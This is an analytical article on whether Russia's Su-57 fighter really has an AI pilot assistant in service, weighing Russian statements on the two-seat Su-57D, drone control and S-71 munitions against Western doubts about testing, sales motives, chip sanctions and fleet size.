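The newest aircraft in the teaming plans is the two-seat Su-57D, which first flew on 19 May 2026. Bogdan, the test pilot, flew it for 40 minutes and said its stability and handling fully matched those of the single-seater. The Su-57D was converted from the prototype T-50-5, which first flew in 2013 and had to be rebuilt after an engine fire and an emergency landing.

UAC is developing the Su-57D as a trainer and as a flying command post for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The person in the rear seat could direct Okhotniks while the pilot flies and fights. Its 40-minute first flight tested whether the modified aircraft flies safely, and nobody reported that it involved a drone.

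It is also uncertain who will buy the aircraft. Rostec said UAC's specialists had developed it "on their own initiative", and TWZ found no sign of formal state backing and no indication of whether the main customer would be Russia or a foreign air force. Ruslan Pukhov, the head of CAST, thinks it is probably aimed at India. An industry source said its international debut could come at the Aero India show in February 2027.

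The second seat is weak evidence against the claim that software can act as a second pilot. An assistant that freed enough of the pilot's attention to manage drones would reduce the need for another person, and TWZ expects the larger canopy to make the aircraft less stealthy and reduce its performance. But a trainer needs two seats anyway, India asked for two seats long ago, and observers also associate China's two-seat stealth fighter, the J-20S, with drone control. Directing a group of drones is also a much bigger job than the routine tasks that officials assign to the software.

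### Three statements about drone control in 2026

On 5 June 2026, seventeen days after the Su-57D's first flight, Rostec told TASS that the Su-57 "can" serve as an airborne command post that coordinates other combat units, including drones. Mamrov reported this under a headline about controlling a "swarm", but the remarks he relayed don't use that word. Rostec did not say whether it meant the single-seat Su-57 or the Su-57D, or which drones the aircraft had coordinated.

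Strelets was more restrained in his Zvezda interview of 14 August. He said that a second cockpit "makes it possible to approach" the control of drones from the air, which he called a key technology of sixth-generation fighters. According to RIA Novosti, he said this mattered especially for swarms and other groups of drones, because the operator could manage them while the other crew member concentrated on the main combat task. He also said in the interview that combat AI was still being developed.

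On 11 September, Badekha, the head of UAC, told the state broadcaster's news site Vesti that the two-seater was in testing and was a "future" command post for networked operations, including controlling drones.

The three statements could be consistent. "Coordinating" could mean only passing target positions to other aircraft, which a single-seat Su-57 might already do, while Strelets and Badekha were talking about commanding drones directly. Rostec may also have used "can" for something the design allows but nobody has yet made work. Where the statements conflict, Strelets and Badekha are more reliable. They run the design bureau and the company that have to build the system, and they described it as unfinished even though both have an interest in making it sound finished. By their account, directing a group of drones from a Su-57 was still a plan in September 2026.

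### Are the S-71s drones?

Some reports pair the Su-57 with a second family of drones, the S-71. Rostec at first called these "multifunctional stealth drones", according to Air Data News. It exhibited two versions beside a Su-57 at an airshow in El Alamein, Egypt, in September 2026. Reuters (2026) called them "drone-like missiles". *Russia Unveils Stealthy Munitions for the Su-57 at El Alamein Airshow* (Satam, 2026) places them between cheap attack drones and cruise missiles.

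The S-71K counts as a missile by that distinction. *Ukraine conflict* (Udoshi, 2026) summarises technical details that Ukrainian military intelligence published in April 2026. The warhead is a 250 kg bomb built into the nose, and the range is up to 300 km. The missile steers by a basic inertial navigation system, which estimates its position from its own measured movements. It has no seeker to find a target at the end of its flight, so after release it flies to a preprogrammed point without further direction from the pilot.

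The S-71M is more capable. It reportedly has day and night cameras, and a human can select targets during the flight, even moving ones. But TWZ reported in *Russia's Stealthy S-71K Air-Launched Missile Seen In New Detail* that this person is a controller on the ground. Unconfirmed Russian reports credited an S-71M with an attack on a Ukrainian rocket launcher in early 2026, but the Russian military attributed the strike to a different weapon, the Geran.

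Ukraine says that Russia has used the S-71K missile in combat since late 2025, but has not said which aircraft launched it. Su-57s have carried S-71s on test flights, so a Su-57 is a reasonable guess. Even a confirmed Su-57 launch would not show the fighter working with a drone. Ukrainian intelligence believes that Russia is only considering launching the S-71K from the S-70 Okhotnik in future, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence releases data on new Russian cruise missile* (2026).

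Vesti reported that Bogdan, speaking in Egypt, praised the Su-57's new air-launched weapons as cheap, hard to detect and "fairly highly intelligent". Rostec had used the same Russian word, *vysokointellektualny*, for the Su-57 itself three months earlier. Bogdan may have been thinking of the S-71M, but if the word also covers a missile that flies to preset coordinates, it is very weak evidence about the fighter's software.

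## Why do Western analysts doubt that the system is in service?

Western analysts have written a lot about the Su-57 but very little about its AI assistant. Most of their doubts concern the fighter's numbers, its electronics or the combat AI that Sukhoi plans to test on the two-seater. These doubts apply to the software in the single-seat cockpit to varying degrees. "In service" is also a high standard, since it requires ordinary squadrons to use the assistant routinely. A prototype flying with it at a test centre would not count.

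### No published test results

The most obvious reason for doubt is that Sukhoi has released nothing an outsider could check. In August 2026, Air Data News wrote that the bureau had given no public evidence of how mature its combat AI and drone control were, and that Moscow often announces advanced capabilities with little technical detail. MiGFlug's *Russia Says Its Two-Seat Su-57 Will Fly Combat AI* (2026) listed the missing details: the software's architecture, its level of autonomy, a timeline, and who or what has the authority to decide. MiGFlug also noted that TASS quoted Strelets directly on drone control but only paraphrased him on combat AI, so his exact wording on the latter is uncertain. According to MiGFlug, the trade publication Army Recognition regarded the combat AI as a development objective, not a demonstrated capability.

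These comments are about the two-seat Su-57D. They apply to the existing assistant too, since Sukhoi has published no error rates or pilot trials for it either.

Missing performance figures are weak evidence that the assistant doesn't work, because air forces keep such data secret. An opponent who knew how the assistant ranks targets could use a fast decoy that it would rank first. Air Data News points out that reliable radar measurements of Western fighters are classified as well.

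Secrecy explains the other gaps less well, because Russia could announce that a particular regiment flies with the assistant without revealing how it works. Strelets, Manturov and the Rosoboronexport official made no such announcement.

### What two American tests disclosed

Lockheed Martin (2025) announced in November that the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, had commanded a drone in flight. The F-22 took off from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, and its pilot used a cockpit interface to order the drone to fly a specific mission profile. Assigning a drone a task in this way is well beyond the formation flying in Russia's 2019 video.

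This press release came from a company that sells aircraft, and it omitted the drone's name and how reliably the drone followed commands. But it stated who gave the commands, from which aircraft and by what means, which is more than the Russian Ministry of Defence disclosed about the Su-57 and the Okhotnik.

The other case is closer to a "second pilot". Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes an assistant for emergencies that runs on an iPad. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model searches checklists and manuals and bases its answer on what it finds. At the US Air Force Test Pilot School, 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers wanted to measure how it affected the pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose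 confusing failures.

Testing the same pilots with and without the assistant is a good way to find out whether it helps, if the researchers varied the order. Pilots who always had the assistant on their second flight might do better because of practice. Stanford Report gave no results because the researchers were still analysing them in January 2026. The test also used an iPad in a business jet, which is very different from a combat system built into a fighter.

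Both American cases were tests, and neither system was fielded. They show how much a country can disclose about a test while keeping the sensitive details secret, but they are not evidence that American squadrons have an assistant that Russian squadrons lack.

### The sales motive

According to www1.ru, Peter Suciu argued in The National Interest that Rosoboronexport had announced the assistant to attract buyers. The site's headline calls him an "NYT analyst", and his words seem to have been translated from English into Russian and back, so his exact phrasing is lost. His argument is still clear enough, and it fits the circumstances, since an arms exporter made the announcement at an arms fair.

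Rostec, the parent company, badly needs foreign customers. Cranny-Evans (2024) explained in *Rostec announces second Su-57 delivery for 2024* that the Russian state does not pay market prices for its weapons. Rostec's chief executive, Sergey Chemezov, told Vladimir Putin in August 2023 that net profit had fallen from 163 billion roubles to 39 billion. He blamed state defence orders that earned the company nothing or lost it money.

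The company's statements about exports are also hard to check. In November 2025 Badekha said that a foreign customer had received its first two Su-57s and that the aircraft had begun combat duty. TWZ's *Su-57 With New Upgrade Options* (2025) noted that no visual confirmation had emerged. Shortly before an arms fair in Kuala Lumpur in April 2026, Rosoboronexport said several partners had ordered the export version, but 19FortyFive reported that the official statements gave no details.

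A sales motive makes a claim less informative, because a keen seller might announce the assistant whether or not it was finished. Suppose a company would announce a finished assistant 95% of the time and an unfinished one 80% of the time. Someone who started out 50% confident that the assistant was finished should move only to about 54% after hearing the announcement. The claim could still be true, since Lockheed Martin has a sales motive too, and few people doubt that its F-22 pilot commanded a drone.

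Robert Farley, an American scholar of air power, argues in National Security Journal's *Russia's New Su-57M Stealth Fighter Could Give the Air Force Trouble* that the prospect of exports also gives Russia a reason to build the assistant, not just to advertise it. He thinks an AI assistant makes a great deal of sense in a single-seat fighter and could appeal to air forces that cannot afford to train their pilots to the highest standard. Russia might sell them a less capable version, perhaps for older aircraft as well. Unlike most Western commentators, Farley takes the assistant seriously, but he offers no evidence of his own that it works and writes only that it "evidently" handles some basic flying tasks.

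### Chips, software and data

The best-documented doubt concerns Russia's access to electronics. In *Vulnerabilities in Sukhoi Production*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, Staykov and Watling (2025) traced the Sukhoi supply chain using trade records, company finances and interviews with people who had worked in the industry. They found that in 2024 the importers that serve UAC's 12 main avionics suppliers received more than $25 million worth of integrated circuits and capacitors, including products from the American brand Texas Instruments and the Japanese brand Murata. Many shipments began in China and passed through obscure distributors in Belarus and Kyrgyzstan.

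Russian-made replacements have had mixed results in tests, especially the high-end chips for avionics and radar. Even those that perform well often need imported ceramics and circuit-board materials. Chips below military grade may overheat or fail. To change a component, a manufacturer must also get an approved laboratory to certify it and must agree the new documents with a defence ministry representative, which is often slow.

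The study covers the Su-57 along with other Sukhoi fighters, but its chart of avionics suppliers is for the older Su-35, and it does not discuss the AI assistant. The same factory in Komsomolsk-on-Amur assembles both the Su-35 and the Su-57, and Polyot, which makes the Su-57's "AI" radio, also makes the Su-35's communications suite. So it is reasonable to expect similar problems with the Su-57's electronics, but Staykov and Watling have not measured them.

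The Khibiny, a pod that protects Russian fighters by sending false signals to enemy radars, existed but was missing from aircraft that needed it. A large consignment due at one Sukhoi factory by 10 November 2021 arrived 115 days late, nine days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Many Russian aircraft flew without the pods in the first phase of the war. An AI assistant could likewise work on a test aircraft long before the squadrons get it.

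There are three good replies to the argument about chips. The $25 million is evidence that the parts get through, as well as that Russia depends on them. The Su-57 fleet is so small that even ten new processor boards for each of 25 aircraft would come to only 250 boards. And an adviser that follows written rules may need no new chips. *Wings Still Clipped?*, a King's College London study of Russian air power under the embargo, says that Russia has adapted with some limited success.

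Suciu doubted Russia's software as well as its hardware. He found it hard to imagine Russian manufacturers keeping up with advances in computing under sanctions, and noted that even deliveries of the American F-35 were suspended for a year because of trouble with new software. That example shows how difficult such work is, but sanctions on chips do not stop programmers from writing code, and Russia has updated other military software during the war. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* credits software updates with improving the radars of Russian air defence systems against different kinds of target.

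A shortage of data may be a bigger obstacle for the parts of the assistant that use machine learning, if there are any. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russian AI matures fastest in companies with both civilian and military customers. These companies have more data than closed military programmes, and more chances to test and retrain their models. The Su-57, which flies in small numbers and under heavy secrecy, has neither advantage.

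Russia does collect military data on a large scale, but mainly about drones. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a systematic effort that began in 2025 gathers drone video, operators' telemetry and strike results. Some of that data could help software recognise vehicles on the ground, but it would be much less useful for ranking enemy fighters 80 km away.

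The aviation writer Tom Cooper is harsher about the aircraft's electronics in general. In *Су-57: історія фантомного проєкту від А до Я*, a history of the Su-57 published by the Ukrainian site iPress, he describes the fighter as having an impressive airframe but outdated equipment inside.

### A small fleet with unnamed upgrades

Outsiders do not know exactly how many Su-57s Russia has. TWZ put deliveries at around 18 between 2022 and the end of 2024. Guy Plopsky, an analyst of Russian air power, gave Cranny-Evans a range of 22 to 28 in November 2024, with most of the uncertainty coming from 2023, when Russia received between 8 and 12. National Security Journal's *Russia's Su-57 Felon Is The Worst Stealth Fighter On Earth* (2026) cites two later figures, from RUSI and the Russian site Ruaviation. The Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi published the most recent estimate in *UAC Delivers Third Batch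 of Su-57 Fighter Jets to Russian Aerospace Forces* (2026).

| Estimate | Date | Aircraft | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plopsky | November 2024 | 22–28 | Production aircraft delivered |
| TWZ | End of 2024 | About 18 | Deliveries since 2022 |
| RUSI | End of 2025 | About 21 | Aircraft built |
| Ruaviation | Start of 2026 | About 30 | Aircraft in service |
| MiGFlug | August 2026 | 30–40 | All aircraft, including prototypes |
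| Militarnyi | November 2026 | 20–25 | Production aircraft delivered |

Some of the figures differ because the sources count different things. Sukhoi built ten prototypes, so Militarnyi's 20–25 is compatible with MiGFlug's 30–40. Other differences are real disagreements. If Plopsky was right that Russia had received at least 22 by November 2024, the four or five delivered in 2026 would bring the total to at least 26, even if none arrived in 2025.

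All the estimates are far below the 76 on order. With 25 aircraft delivered and about five more arriving each year, Russia would need another ten years to complete the order. A fire in April 2026 damaged the workshop that makes around 300 types of composite parts for the Su-57. Harry Kazianis, who wrote the "worst stealth fighter" article, said the fire had halted production. But UAC delivered more aircraft in September and November, and Rostec said further batches were in production. The factory may have assembled these aircraft from parts it made before the fire, in which case the damage could still slow later deliveries.

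On its own, the small fleet is a weak reason to doubt that the assistant is in service, because new software is easier to install on 25 fighters than on 250. The fleet's size matters more for what "in service" could mean, since only a few dozen pilots might be using the assistant even if every Su-57 had it.

The lack of detail about upgrades is a better reason for doubt. In February 2026 UAC delivered Su-57s in what it called a new technical configuration, with improved onboard systems and weapons. If any production aircraft carry the assistant, these are good candidates. UAC said they could use new air-to-air weapons, but according to Air Data News it did not disclose what had changed in the onboard systems or how many aircraft it had delivered. Air Data News could make out two fighters in one of the photographs.

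UAC made a similar announcement on 19 November 2026. Kommersant's *ОАК передала ВКС России партию модернизированных Су-57* (2026) reports that the new batch had updated onboard systems, and that UAC praised the fighter's combat record and its stealthy cruise missiles. Militarnyi could see only one aircraft in the pictures. Neither Air Data News nor Kommersant reports any mention of an AI assistant in these announcements, although Rosoboronexport had been advertising it since May 2025. A company that wants to sell the assistant abroad would have good reason to mention that the Russian air force had just received it. The omission is not conclusive, because "onboard systems" could include the assistant, but it is stronger evidence than the size of the fleet.

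Analysts also cannot use photographs to confirm that the system is in service, because new software usually leaves no visible sign. Hardware changes are easier to see. Plopsky could tell from pictures that the aircraft delivered by late 2024 still had the older engine, and visitors to the 2025 Dubai Airshow could see that a prototype's cockpit had one wide screen in place of two smaller ones. For software, outsiders depend on UAC to tell them which aircraft have it.

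It is also unclear which version of the fighter is supposed to carry the assistant. Farley described it in 2025 as part of the Su-57M, an improved version with a new engine. In 2024, RUSI's *Damaged Su-57 Emphasises the Vulnerability of Russian Airbases Near Ukraine* reported that Russia was waiting for the Su-57M before beginning full-rate production. MiGFlug wrote in August 2026 that the Su-57 was still flying with the older engine. If only the Su-57M has the assistant, few if any squadron aircraft can have it. However, the Russian statements of May 2025 referred simply to the Su-57, and Sukhoi could install the software without waiting for the new engine.

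### Criticism that misses the assistant

Some well-known criticism of the Su-57 has little to do with the second pilot. In September 2026 Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, told Newsweek that Russia was very unlikely to turn the design into a viable sixth-generation fighter. RUSI's *Russia Is Trying to Make Its Disappointing Su-57 a Six-Gen Fighter Jet* (2026) summarises his reasons: the new sixth-generation designs are much larger, and they are meant to fly for much longer and carry many more weapons internally. Better software would not remove these limits of the Su-57's airframe, but they do not prevent Sukhoi from installing a useful assistant in the aircraft it already has. Air Data News reports that Sukhoi itself calls the result a "5+" aircraft and does not suggest that the Su-57D would become a sixth-generation fighter.

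Other criticism is careless. Kazianis repeats a claim that the Su-57's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an aircraft reflects radar, is about 1,000 times that of the F-35. Yet he also gives figures of 0.1 to 1 square metre for the Su-57 and 0.05 for the F-35, a ratio of only 2 to 20. A radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of the cross-section, so a factor of 1,000 would let the same radar detect the Su-57 from nearly six times as far away as the F-35, while a factor of 20 would make it only about twice as far. Air Data News considers all such published figures of little value.

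TWZ wrote in May 2026 that Western skepticism about the Su-57 had sometimes been unfair but also had understandable reasons, including low production, sanctions, limited use in combat and persistent questions about stealth. Low production and sanctions have some bearing on whether squadrons have the assistant, but the questions about stealth do not.
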